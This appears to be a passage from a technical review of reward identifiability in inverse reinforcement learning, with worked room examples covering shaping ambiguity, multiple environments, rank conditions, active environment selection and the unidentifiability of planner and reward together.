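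Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that earlier analyses missed important structure by leaving the next state out of the reward. The two-room example suggests why. Suppose the observer has settled on the second reward, and the door then jams, so that trying to switch rooms leaves her where she is. If the 9.31 in B is for trying to leave, she will now try the door 99.99 per cent of the time. If it is for arriving in A, a failed attempt earns the same 0.31 as staying, and she will try the door half the time, as before.

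While the door worked, an observer could not tell these two readings apart. The second predicts the same behaviour as the indifferent reward even after the door jams, because shaping that depends on her actual moves cancels out under any transition rules. The first predicts different behaviour once the door jams, because its rewards were balanced for a working door. So an observer who picks the wrong v may still predict well in a changed environment, provided the discount factor stays the same and the reward depends on the outcome of an action rather than the attempt.

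### Continuous states and actions

Theorem 1 assumes a finite set of states and actions, which a robot arm or a car does not have. Cao and colleagues also solved one continuous case, a later version of Kalman's problem in which an agent steers a single quantity and the reward is a quadratic function of that quantity and the action. Even an observer who knows the reward is quadratic can only narrow its six coefficients to a family with three free numbers, one of which is the constant term.

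Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the general result to continuous spaces, for tasks of fixed length with bounded rewards. They prove that a change to the reward leaves the distribution of trajectories the same exactly when it is a shaping plus a change the demonstrator has zero probability of encountering. The second part is new. For example, a driver has zero probability of being at exactly 31.4159… metres from a junction, so the reward at that point could be anything. They also show that every noisy demonstrator in a given environment has the same zero-probability events, whatever her reward, so the observer doesn't need to know the reward to tell which parts of it have no effect on the demonstrations.

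Their result is most useful when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Some combinations of weights may then amount to a shaping, and the observer cannot learn them from any amount of data. These combinations are exactly the directions in which the demonstrator's best achievable value, as a function of the weights, has zero curvature, so the observer can find them by computing that curvature. They are the same for every setting of the weights. In the other directions, the squared error, weighted by the curvature, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories.

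They also show that IRL reduces to imitation learning if the observer puts no useful restriction on the reward. Setting v = 0 in Theorem 1 gives Rawat and Rust's log-probability reward, λ log π(a | s), which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call *myopic* because under it the future is worth the same whichever state the demonstrator reaches. Searching among rewards of this kind with a standard IRL method is equivalent to fitting the policy directly to the recorded actions.

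### Comparing demonstrations with other data

People can also judge behaviour without producing it, commonly by choosing the better of two trajectories. Skalse and colleagues compare such data sources by which reward functions each one fails to distinguish.

Shaping changes the total reward of an endless trajectory only by an amount that depends on where the trajectory starts, because every deposit eventually comes back. In the two rooms, every endless trajectory from A is worth −6.9 under both rewards. A *fragment*, a trajectory that stops after some number of steps, can end before a deposit comes back. Moving from A to B and stopping there is worth −0.69 under the first reward and −9.69 under the second.

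| What the observer has | What stays open | Separates the two rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal demonstrator's policy | Every reward that makes the policy optimal, including all shapings and rescalings | No |
| A noisy demonstrator's policy, λ known | Shaping and S′-redistribution | No |
| A ranking of endless trajectories from one state | At least shaping and scale | No |
| Noisy comparisons of endless trajectories from one state, noise level known | Shaping, and rewards in places she cannot reach from there | No |
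| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length, noise level known | Nothing, for transitions that can happen | Yes |

The second row also covers the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, whose action values assume that she will act optimally afterward. Her choices show how far each action falls short of the best one, but the value of each state can again be anything.

Noise helps with comparisons for the same reason it helps with actions, because how often a person prefers one trajectory to another shows how much better it is. Comparisons of fragments reveal more about the reward because a fragment can be as short as one step. If the observer knows how much better "stay in A twice" is than "stay in A once", they know the discounted reward for the second stay. But this assumes that people judge a fragment only by what happens in it. Someone who thinks "at least she ends up in B, which is a good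 place to be" is also counting future rewards, which brings back the ambiguity.

A noisy demonstrator's policy is enough for an observer to compute the best policy in the same environment, because the remaining ambiguity comes from shaping and S′-redistribution, and neither changes which policy is best. A ranking of trajectories may not be enough. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, x and 1, and the ranking shows only that x is in the middle. If one action leads to x for certain and another leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability, the first is better when x is above 0.5 and worse when it is below, but the ranking is the same in both cases.

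### Rewards that ignore the action

One way to fix the free numbers is to assume that the reward depends on the state alone. All the actions in a state then earn the same immediate reward, so any preference among them must come from where they lead:

λ log[π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = γ × (expected v after a − expected v after b).

Her frequencies now reveal v itself, up to a constant.

The three rooms L, M and G show how much this helps. Suppose a noisy demonstrator with λ = 1 goes left from M 10 per cent of the time, stays 20 per cent and goes right 70 per cent. Then v(M) exceeds v(L) by log(20/10)/0.9 = 0.77, and v(G) exceeds v(L) by log(70/10)/0.9 = 2.16. Theorem 1's formula then gives rewards of −1.39 for L, −1.53 for M and −0.61 for G. If we rescale the rewards so that L's is 0 and G's is 1, M's is −0.19, whereas the optimal demonstrator's walk was consistent with any reward for M from −9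 to 1.

The observer can partly test the assumption. The same v implies that she goes right from L exactly half the time, so if she does so 80 per cent of the time, no reward that ignores actions fits. Cao and colleagues give the general test, a system with one equation for each state and action but only one unknown for each state, so most policies would fail it. Passing shows that some reward that ignores actions fits, but it does not confirm the assumption, because all the action-dependent rewards from Theorem 1 still fit as well.

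Even when the assumption is true, we can identify her reward function only if the environment gives her the right choices. Suppose she goes from home to one of two offices and must return home before going to an office again. We can learn from her choices which office she prefers, but not whether she prefers offices to home, because she never gets to choose between them. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to the reward for home and subtracting 1/0.9 from the reward for each office doesn't change her behaviour, because she always alternates and the changes cancel.

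Cao and colleagues turn this into an exact condition. Two states are *linked* if she can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. When transitions are deterministic, her behaviour identifies a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. The three rooms meet this condition because she can reach all of them in one step from M. The example with two offices fails it because the offices are linked to each other but not to home. When transitions involve chance, the same condition works as long as each state offers at least as many actions as there are possible next states, and no action's transition probabilities are a mixture of the other actions' probabilities.

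Adversarial IRL, a popular method that Fu, Luo and Levine published in 2018, relies on a similar idea. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's moves from a learner's, while the learner trains to fool the classifier. The classifier scores each move as g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is meant to recover the reward and h to absorb the shaping. Kang shows that if training succeeds perfectly, the total score equals log π(a | s), which an observer could have found by counting the expert's moves. The method splits this score correctly into g and h only if the reward depends on the state alone, the transitions are deterministic, the states are linked and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

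### A deadline

A deadline can also remove the ambiguity, even if the reward depends on the action. Kuno Kim, Garg and colleagues showed this for deterministic environments in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and Cao and colleagues extended the result to stochastic ones.

Suppose the demonstrator in the two rooms knows that she has two steps left and that nothing afterwards matters to her. On the last step, her choices depend only on the immediate rewards. Under the first reward in the table, she still picks at random. Under the second, if she is in A, she stays there 99.99 per cent of the time, because leaving would lose her 9 that she could never recover. The two rewards were indistinguishable when she had an endless future, but her action probabilities on the last step distinguish them.

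In general, her choices on the last step show how the actions in each state compare, and her earlier choices show how the states compare. Suppose she picks each action with equal probability on the last step in both rooms, but with two steps left she switches from A to B 71 per cent of the time. Both actions in A earn the same reward, so she must be switching because B's rewards are higher. The difference is log(71/29)/0.9, so each step in B is worth about 1 more than a step in A.

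A deadline can identify the reward up to a constant because each additional time step gives the observer new probabilities without adding new rewards to find. If the reward can change from step to step, however, each step adds its own unknowns, and Cao and colleagues show that a deadline then doesn't reduce the ambiguity. Like a deadline, observing the demonstrator in a second environment identifies the reward up to a constant in most cases.

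The environment must again be varied enough. In a deterministic environment, if the demonstrator can stay in her starting state and can reach every other state within d steps, a deadline of d + 1 steps suffices. It also suffices to have two round trips from the start whose lengths have no common factor greater than 1. For example, if the round trips take 2 and 3 steps and every state is at most one step from the start, a deadline of 7 steps works. The environment of the woman with two offices doesn't meet the requirement here either. All her round trips take an even number of steps, so the time left determines whether she is at home or at work, and she never chooses between them.

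Using a deadline takes more data, because her behaviour depends on the time left and the observer has to watch many separate runs from start to finish. The observer must also know what she expects after the deadline. Suppose ending up in B will be worth 10 to her later, for reasons outside the task. Under the second reward, switching from A on the last step is then worth −9.69 + 0.9 × 10 = −0.69, the same as staying, so she picks at random to the end. An observer who believes nothing matters to her after the deadline will conclude that she is indifferent.

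## The same demonstrator watched in several environments

In the three rooms, the demonstrator's walk from L through M to G showed only that r, her reward for M, was somewhere from −9 to 1. The range was this wide because M was on the only route to G. Suppose there is now a second route from L to G, a detour through k empty rooms, each worth 0 like L.

Stepping into M is still worth 9 + r to her. Stepping into the first empty room is worth 10 × 0.9^k, because G is then k steps away. So she goes through M only if

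r ≥ 10 × 0.9^k − 9.

| Empty rooms on the detour | She goes through M only if |
|---|---|
| 0 (a door straight from L to G) | r ≥ 1 |
| 1 | r ≥ 0 |
| 2 | r ≥ −0.9 |
| 3 | r ≥ −1.71 |
| 10 | r ≥ −5.51 |

If she takes a detour of one room but not a detour of two, r lies between −0.9 and 0. Observing two extra walks has narrowed the range of possible values for r from a width of 10 to 0.9.

A risky passage can separate values of r between 0 and 1, which detours can't do. Suppose the passage leads from L to G with probability p and otherwise to an empty room next to G. Entering it is worth 10p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + p, so she prefers M only if r is at least p.

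A new environment also separates the two noisy demonstrators in rooms A and B, who behaved identically at a discount factor of 0.9. One was indifferent to everything, and the other paid a deposit of 9 for each step that ended in B and got 10 back one step later. If both use a discount factor of 0.5 instead, the indifferent one still picks each action half the time. For the other, the refund is worth only 5 when she pays the deposit, so each step that ends in B brings a net loss of 4. Her odds of choosing A over B are e⁴ to 1, or about 55 to 1, so she stays in A, and leaves B, about 98 per cent of the time.

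An observer can make a demonstrator act as if she were less patient by ending the task at random. If she discounts by 0.9 per step and the task stops after each step with probability 4/9, a reward one step ahead is worth 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5 times as much to her as the same reward now. This works only if she believes those odds and cares about nothing that happens after the task ends.

### Two kinds of ambiguity

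Amin and Singh were, to their knowledge, the first in IRL to study an observer who chooses the environments. They point out that a driver can take the same car over several terrains, and that a psychologist decides how to lay out a mouse's maze.

They divide the ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational unidentifiability* covers the reward's scale, any constant added to it and the possibility that she is indifferent to everything, and no experiment removes it. *Experimental unidentifiability* is ambiguity between rewards that would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the ones observed so far, so observing her in more environments can remove it.

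To set the first kind aside, they shift and rescale every non-constant reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. They then prove that two rewards that depend only on the state give the same optimal policies in every possible environment exactly when their rescaled versions are equal. The harder half of the proof takes any two rescaled rewards that differ and constructs an environment where their optimal policies differ. If the two rewards have different best or worst states, a choice between two states is enough. If the best and worst states are the same but one reward gives state s a value of 0.3 and the other gives it 0.6, the observer can offer a choice between s and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability 0.45 and to the worst state otherwise. Someone with the first reward gambles, and someone with the second stays in s.

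The consistent set after several experiments is the overlap of the separate consistent sets, so it can shrink but never grow.

### Environments of the observer's own design

Amin and Singh first let the observer choose any transition rules, including trapdoors between any two rooms. In this setting, their method has two stages, both based on binary search.

The first stage is a knockout tournament to find the best state. The observer pairs up the states and arranges the transitions so that, in each pair, the demonstrator can either stay where she is or move to the other state. She likes the state she chooses at least as much as the other. One environment tests all the pairs at once, so each new environment halves the number of candidates. A second tournament finds the worst state.

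In the second stage, she can never leave the best or worst state once she reaches it. In every other state, she can stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability q and to the worst state otherwise. If she takes the gamble, her reward for the current state is at most q on the 0-to-1 scale, and if she stays, it is at least q. The observer adjusts q separately for each state and halves the remaining range of possible rewards for every state with each new environment.

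For d states and an error of at most ε, the method needs on the order of log(d/ε) environments. With 100 states and an error of 0.01, that is about 20.

Suppose r is really −5 in the three rooms. The tournaments show that G is the best room and M the worst, so only L's position between them is unknown. Its true position is 5/6, or about 0.83, of the way from M to G. She refuses gambles with q = 0.5 and q = 0.75, accepts 0.875 and refuses 0.8125. On the old scale, with L at 0 and G at 1, those four choices put r between −7 and −4.33.

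Amin and Singh don't think a real observer has this much power. The observer also has to see her complete policy in each environment, including what she would do in rooms she never enters. Still, the result shows that if a demonstrator plans perfectly and wants the same thing throughout, the ambiguity that affects behaviour comes from the choice of experiments. This contradicts the common impression that IRL is hopelessly ambiguous whatever the observer does.

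### Choosing from a limited set

More often an observer has a fixed list of possible environments and can use only a few of them. Amin and Singh propose choosing the next one greedily. For each candidate environment, the observer works out the least informative behaviour the demonstrator could show there, given what is already known, and then picks the environment where that behaviour would remove the most volume from the set of reward functions consistent with the behaviour seen so far.

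The greedy method works reasonably well because experiments have diminishing returns. An observation never removes more volume later in the process than it would have removed earlier. Suppose the best strategy can guarantee removing a certain volume in n experiments. Amin and Singh prove that the greedy method comes within ε of that volume after n × ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the total volume of the rewards considered. If ε is 1 per cent of V, the greedy method needs at most about 4.6 times as many experiments as the best strategy.

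Volume depends on how the observer weights different rewards, so the observer again needs a prior. The prior does less harm here than it did as a selection rule, because a badly chosen weighting leads the observer to waste experiments but doesn't exclude any reward that fits the behaviour.

Amin and Singh tested the method on a simulated agent in a 10-by-10 grid. The observer could change the grid only by building walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. The agent's discount factor was 0.8. The observer had to learn where the rewards were and how large they were relative to each other. The error is the largest mistake in any square's reward, averaged over 20 runs.

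| Method | Mazes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single maze, with the best penalty weight | 1 | above 5 |
| Best method that ignores earlier results | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy | 25 | 0.27 |

The single-maze error is lower than one could expect in practice, because it is the best result from 100 random mazes and many settings of Ng and Russell's penalty, selected using the true reward. Even so, it is more than half of the largest reward. An error of 0.97 is still almost enough to miss one of the smaller rewards completely, but an error of 0.27 is small enough to tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 0. The methods that chose mazes at random stopped improving, perhaps because typical random mazes provided no further information.

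The greedy method also has to output a single reward at the end, which it chooses with a version of the same margin rule. If the penalty weight is about 1 or more, that reward collapses towards zero, as before. Below that, the weight makes little difference. After 25 mazes, the set of rewards consistent with the demonstrations is small enough that it matters less which one the method chooses.

### Two environments for a noisy demonstrator

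In each environment, an optimal demonstrator's behavior answers one yes-or-no question per state about her reward, so the observer has to narrow the reward down gradually. A noisy demonstrator reveals more in each environment, and two environments can be enough to identify her reward, even if it depends on the action.

In Theorem 2, Cao and colleagues consider an observer who knows the policies of two noisy demonstrators with the same reward but different discount factors or transition rules. They prove that if the two environments are *value-distinguishing*, either no reward fits both policies or the reward is identified up to a constant.

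To see what the condition means, recall that the observer of one environment can't detect a shaping of the reward. A change goes undetected in both environments only if it is a shaping in both. The environments are value-distinguishing if no such change exists apart from adding a constant. Formally, the equation

w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s′)] for every state and action

must force at least one of the functions w₁ and w₂ to be constant. Here E₁ and E₂ are averages over the next state in each environment. With n states and k actions there are nk equations for 2n unknowns, so the condition usually holds if her actions have varied enough effects.

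The two rooms show how the theorem works. Let x be v(B) − v(A) when she discounts by 0.9, and y the same difference when she discounts by 0.5. The observer doesn't know either number, but Theorem 1 gives a formula for her rewards in each environment, and the two formulas must agree. For the demonstrator who pays deposits, her log-odds are 0 in the first environment and 4 in the second. Comparing the reward for staying in A with the reward for switching to B gives

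0.9x = 4 + 0.5y.

Comparing the reward for staying in A with the reward for staying in B gives

−0.1x = 4 − 0.5y.

Adding the two equations gives 0.8x = 8, so x = 10. This is the value difference behind her reward function, and every other reward follows from it. For the indifferent demonstrator, both 4s become 0s, so x = 0.

Cao and colleagues repeated their experiment with 10 states and 5 actions, this time giving the program the agent's exact policies for discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25. The program now consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with numerical error about a tenth as large as before. In their continuous example with quadratic rewards, a second discount factor is always enough.

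#### Environments that are too similar

Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 are nearly useless in practice, although in theory they identify the reward just as well as 0.9 and 0.5. To find x in the two rooms, the observer takes a weighted average of two measured changes in log-odds and divides it by the difference between the discount factors. If that average is off by 0.1, the error in x is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 with factors of 0.9 and 0.5, but 0.1/0.01 = 10 with factors of 0.9 and 0.89. An error of 10 is as large as the difference between wanting nothing and paying deposits.

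At 0.89, the demonstrator who pays deposits would choose A 52.5 per cent of the time and the indifferent one 50 per cent, so an observer would need many visits to be sure which one they were watching.

Such a system of equations is *poorly conditioned*, meaning that small errors in the data cause large errors in the solution. Cao and colleagues point out that good conditioning is often essential, because an observer can only estimate policies and transition rules. Knowing whether two environments are value-distinguishing is therefore not enough to plan an experiment.

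### Checking the condition

The definition of value-distinguishing environments involves every possible pair of functions, which makes it awkward to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. For each action a, write the two blocks

[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

side by side, where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ are the tables of transition probabilities for a in the two environments. Then stack these rows for all the actions. The *rank* of the resulting matrix is the number of independent equations it contains. With n states, two noisy demonstrators identify their shared reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. The missing 1 is the constant. In the two rooms with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the rank is 3, exactly as required.

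Rolland and colleagues checked the condition on 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and it held every time. It also held for a grid of 100 squares in which a move went to a random neighbouring square 20 per cent of the time in one environment and 40 per cent in the other.

Rank has the same weakness as the original condition, because a tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can make a useless pair of environments appear to pass. Rolland and colleagues therefore replace the exact test with a margin. The observer computes the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to losing another independent equation. The pair passes if this value exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions and ε bounds the error in each transition table. For the two rooms, the test tolerates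 an ε of about 0.18 when the second discount factor is 0.5, but only 0.004 when it is 0.89. The number of samples needed grows as 1/ε², so the second case could take around 2,000 times as many.

If the environments differ only in their discount factor, the condition becomes the one for identifying a reward that doesn't depend on actions in a single environment. The example of the woman with two offices again doesn't meet this condition, so watching her at another discount factor doesn't show whether she prefers home to work.

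#### Things she cannot influence

Some parts of a state, such as the weather or a share index, change by themselves. Rolland and colleagues call such a variable *exogenous* if its next value depends only on its present value, and not on the demonstrator's actions or the rest of the state. They prove that if the state includes an exogenous variable, watching any number of demonstrators in environments where it stays exogenous cannot identify an unrestricted reward, even up to a constant.

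If we add 5 to every reward on rainy days, the demonstrator's total changes by the same expected amount whatever she does, so she has no reason to act differently. This is also true in a wetter town. We can learn whether rain makes her prefer the bus to walking, but not whether she likes rain.

Unlike the random environments, many real ones have variables of this kind; Rolland and colleagues mention customer demand, wildfires and stock prices. But the ambiguity about rain is harmless as long as she can't affect how much rain she gets. It matters if someone uses the inferred reward to predict whether she would move to a drier town, because she would then be partly choosing her weather.

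Assumptions about the form of the reward can also remove this ambiguity. In a standard economic model of a firm, the state consists of the firm's capital and a productivity level that it can't control. Rolland and colleagues divided each into 20 values, giving 400 states, and used two environments that differed in how much productivity fluctuated. The rank was 552, below the required 799. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's output, its remaining capital after depreciation, and its investment. With that assumption, they could identify the weights exactly, with no constant left over. Their simulation generated the true reward from the same three features, so it doesn't show what happens if the assumed features are wrong.

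### Predicting without identifying

An observer who only wants to predict behaviour in a third environment needs less information. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with the demonstrator's behaviour in the first two environments leads to the right policy in the third if and only if watching the demonstrator there would not rule out any more rewards. They express this as another rank condition. Checking it requires knowing the third environment's transition rules, but not how the demonstrator behaves there.

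The condition can hold for environments that look quite different. In the model of the firm without the three features, the firm was observed in two environments, where productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. Every reward consistent with the firm's behavior in both still gave the right investment policy in a third environment, where the standard deviation was 0.6. The unresolved part of the reward concerned things the firm couldn't influence in any of the three environments.

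Rolland and colleagues also tested a windy grid with 400 states, in which the state includes the wind's direction and the wind pushes the agent one square. One demonstrator was not enough to predict behaviour under a new distribution of winds. Each additional demonstrator, up to four, reduced the ambiguity, but a fifth did not reduce it further. With four, any reward consistent with all the demonstrators gave the right policy for every new wind distribution, although the reward was still not identified. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of demonstrators needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

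A similar result holds when her discount factor, or patience, changes but the transition rules stay the same. Watching her at two discount factors is enough to predict her at any third, provided at least one action *commutes* with all the others, meaning that taking it before another action leads to the same places as taking it afterwards. Staying put always commutes, so the result covers any environment in which she can stay wherever she is. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the prediction also worked on a plain grid, where moves fail to commute at the edges.

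### Which environment to try next

These theorems give conditions under which a group of environments is good enough, but not an efficient way to find such a group. Amin and Singh's greedy method chooses environments for an optimal demonstrator. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does the same for a noisy one and adds a guarantee on the number of demonstrations. Choosing environments this way is useful when the environment is easy to change and demonstrations are hard to collect. For example, a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for every recording.

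The setting has a finite list of environments, tasks of fixed length, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. As in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis, the curvature of the demonstrator's best achievable value measures how much a demonstration reveals about each combination of weights. The observer adds up the curvature from every demonstration so far. An environment is worth trying if it has high curvature for combinations of weights where the total is still low.

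The curvature depends on the reward, so this calculation needs a rough estimate of the reward. To get one, the observer starts with a warm-up, trying every environment in turn. After that, the observer always picks the environment with the largest estimated gain. This gain also bounds how badly the current reward estimate could perform in an environment, so the observer is also picking the environment where the estimate's predictions have the weakest guarantee.

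After n rounds, the worst loss across the list is roughly proportional to 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, and this rate does not depend on the number of environments. The squared error in the weights shrinks at the same rate. Near the right weights, the loss grows only with the square of the error, because a slightly wrong policy is almost as good as the best one. The guarantee extends to environments outside the list, except for any part of the reward that matters there but that no listed environment reveals.

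In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The warm-up is the weak point of the theory, because the length the proof requires grows with the number of environments, and the information the warm-up must collect grows with the fourth power of the task's length. The experiments used a much shorter warm-up, and the method still did well.

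#### When a teacher chooses

In *machine teaching*, the person who chooses the environments already knows the reward and wants to convey it with as few examples as possible. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* studies a teacher who can use demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops in many environments.

Each piece of feedback gives one or more inequalities on the reward weights, and the layout of the environment determines which inequalities feedback there can give. In one example, two small grids have the same two kinds of square, white and grey, in different arrangements. Every reward consistent with optimal behaviour in the first grid is also consistent with optimal behaviour in the second, but the reverse is false. A learner taught in the first grid can therefore act correctly in both, while one taught in the second may fail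 in the first.

The proposed method lists every distinct inequality that the training environments can produce. It then repeatedly adds the environment that supplies the most inequalities not yet covered, and chooses individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way. The baseline is a teacher with the same budget who picks feedback at random from all the environments.

The test used 50 grids of 6 by 6 squares, 10 of which the learner never saw during teaching. On those 10, the learner had no losses after careful teaching with any type of feedback, but substantial losses after random teaching. In a second set of environments, where the agent had to avoid lava, losses after careful teaching were close to zero. For demonstrations, careful teaching used an average of 4.3 environments in the first test, and random teaching used 5.2. Since these numbers are so close, most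 of the improvement must come from which environments and examples the teacher picked.

The best type of feedback depended on how much feedback was available. With five pieces of feedback in one grid, demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards most, because a single demonstration is preferred to many alternatives at once. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best, since they can rank any two trajectories. But in the lava environments, comparisons chosen at random did worse than emergency stops, because two random trajectories rarely differ in whether they touch lava, whereas people press the stop button just before contact with it.

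These results show how much a good choice of environments can achieve. But an observer who doesn't know the reward can't copy the method directly, because the teacher uses the true reward to work out what each piece of feedback will reveal.

#### When other people are part of the environment

In a game, each player is part of the other players' environment, so an observer who is also a player can change the demonstrator's environment by behaving differently. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies repeated games in which a *leader* commits to a policy and a noisy *follower* responds. Its main example is a ranger who chooses patrols without knowing what a poacher wants.

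Suppose the ranger patrols the north of a park on half of the days, at random. A poacher gets 0 in the south. In the north, one poacher gets 4 if the ranger is away and −4 if the ranger is there, while another gets 1 or −1. Both average 0 in the north, so both go there half the time, and longer records of where they go would not distinguish them. If the ranger patrols the north on three days out of four, the averages become −2 and −0.5. With λ = 1, the first poacher then goes north 12 per cent of the time and the second 38 per cent.

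Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no fixed policy for the leader reveals enough about the follower to guarantee good play later, even with unlimited observations. Their method therefore varies the leader's policy to learn about the follower. After K rounds, the leader's loss is roughly proportional to 1/√K, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate in the hardest games. This is slower than the 1/n rate for a single demonstrator, presumably because a small error about the follower can make the leader choose a quite different policy.

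### If she changes along with the environment

These results all assume that the demonstrator keeps the same reward and the same way of planning when her environment changes. If the observer watches two people, both must want the same things, which is a stronger assumption.

The data can partly test this. Under Theorem 2, there may be no reward that fits both policies, and there are usually more equations than unknowns. With 10 states and 5 actions, value-distinguishing environments give 50 equations, of which only 19 are independent, so a shared reward has to pass 31 checks. The two rooms give one check, which is that changing the discount factor must shift the demonstrator's log-odds for A over B by the same amount in both rooms. If the log-odds rise by 4 in room A and by 1 in room B, something besides her discount factor has changed.

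She can also pass the check when the assumption is false. Suppose the demonstrator who pays deposits is less sure of herself in the unfamiliar version of the task, so that λ rises from 1 to 2. Her log-odds for A are then 2 in both rooms instead of 4. An observer who still believes that λ is 1 finds her choices consistent with that belief and infers x = 5, when the truth is 10. The observer then concludes that leaving B is worth 4.31 to her, when it is worth 9.31.

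An optimal demonstrator's habits can mislead the observer in the same way. Suppose she has walked through M for years, and the builder adds a door straight from L to G overnight. The next morning she goes through M as usual. The first row of the detour table now requires r to be at least 1, and her original walk requires it to be at most 1, so the observer concludes that she likes M exactly as much as the goal. But she may not have noticed the door. If she later takes a two-room detour to avoid M, no value of r fits, and the observer learns that one of the assumptions is wrong but not which one.

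*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that its guarantees still hold if the assumed noise level is wrong or the demonstrator isn't quite optimal, with an extra error proportional to how far her behaviour falls short of the model. Rolland and colleagues show that their results also hold for a wider class of noisy demonstrators, those modelled with other smooth penalties in place of entropy, but they leave open whether any of these models describes real people better. Both extensions assume that the demonstrator's reward stays the same.

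As a simple check for lasting changes, the observer can return the demonstrator to the first environment at the end. If she behaves differently there than she did before, her reward or her planning has changed during the experiment. If she behaves the same, the observer can rule out a lasting change, but she may still have planned differently in the new environment.

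## A demonstrator whose way of planning is unknown

A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, ask what an observer should conclude about her goals. Most people would say that she wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work, a common error called the planning fallacy. But she might have acted the same way if she had overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Treating her mistake as random noise doesn't help the observer choose between these explanations, because each involves an error in a particular direction.

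In the earlier cases, the observer knew how the demonstrator turned her wishes into actions. Without that knowledge, the observer has to infer both the planner and the reward from the same behaviour.

### Any reward fits some planner

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats a planner as a function p that turns a reward function R into a policy. The function p represents all of a person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair (p, R) explains her policy π if p(R) = π.

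Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given. So if nothing is known about the planner, behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

The three rooms L, M and G give some examples. The demonstrator walks to G from wherever she starts and stays there. All of these pairs explain her walk exactly:

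| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational: maximises total reward | 1 for each step in G, 0 elsewhere |
| Perverse: minimises total reward | −1 for each step in G, 0 elsewhere |
| Indifferent: walks to G whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action she actually takes, 0 for the others |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action she actually takes, 0 for the others |

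Most of us would pick the rational pair. The perverse pair is its opposite, in which she hates G and is so bad at getting what she wants that she always ends up there. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs *degenerate* because each copies her behaviour into the planner or into the reward.

### Why more environments don't help

Amin and Singh proved that observing an optimal demonstrator in enough environments removes all the ambiguity that affects behaviour. Their result depends on knowing that she is optimal.

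The builder cannot distinguish someone who maximises R from someone who minimises −R by adding a detour, a risky passage or a trapdoor. Both rank every possible route in the same order, so they make the same choice in every building. In Amin and Singh's knockout tournament, both keep choosing G. An observer would conclude that G is the best room if they assumed a rational planner, and the worst if they assumed a perverse one.

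The indifferent planner also remains possible, because it can be defined to do whatever she does in every building. New environments can rule out the greedy pair if the reward must stay the same across environments. For example, if stepping right from L now leads to a dead end, a greedy planner that gets a reward of 1 for stepping right will still take that step, but she won't.

The perverse pair matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help her. Suppose a robot must act for her, starting from L, and knows only that one of the top two pairs in the table is correct. Going straight to G is worth 8.1 under the rational pair's reward and −8.1 under the perverse pair's, while staying in L is worth 0 under both. Whatever the robot does, its losses under the two rewards, each measured against the best policy for that reward, add up to 8.1, so it loses at least 4.05 under one of them. The general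 result, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, is that for any policy the robot might choose, there is a reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't rule out the perverse and indifferent planners, even though they look contrived.

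They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. In a large building, listing what the demonstrator does in every room takes many lines, but saying that she heads for G takes only one. This doesn't favour the rational pair over the indifferent one, because the indifferent planner can contain the same line, "head for G", as a fixed rule of behaviour instead of something she wants.

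The general argument works in the same way. Suppose the shortest program for her policy takes 1,000 bits, and simple conversions take 20 bits each. Running a planner on its paired reward produces her policy, so any pair that explains her behaviour must take at least 980 bits. A short, fixed conversion turns her policy into the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy pair, so each of these takes at most 1,020 bits. All three are therefore within 40 bits of the minimum, and the correct pair can't be much simpler.

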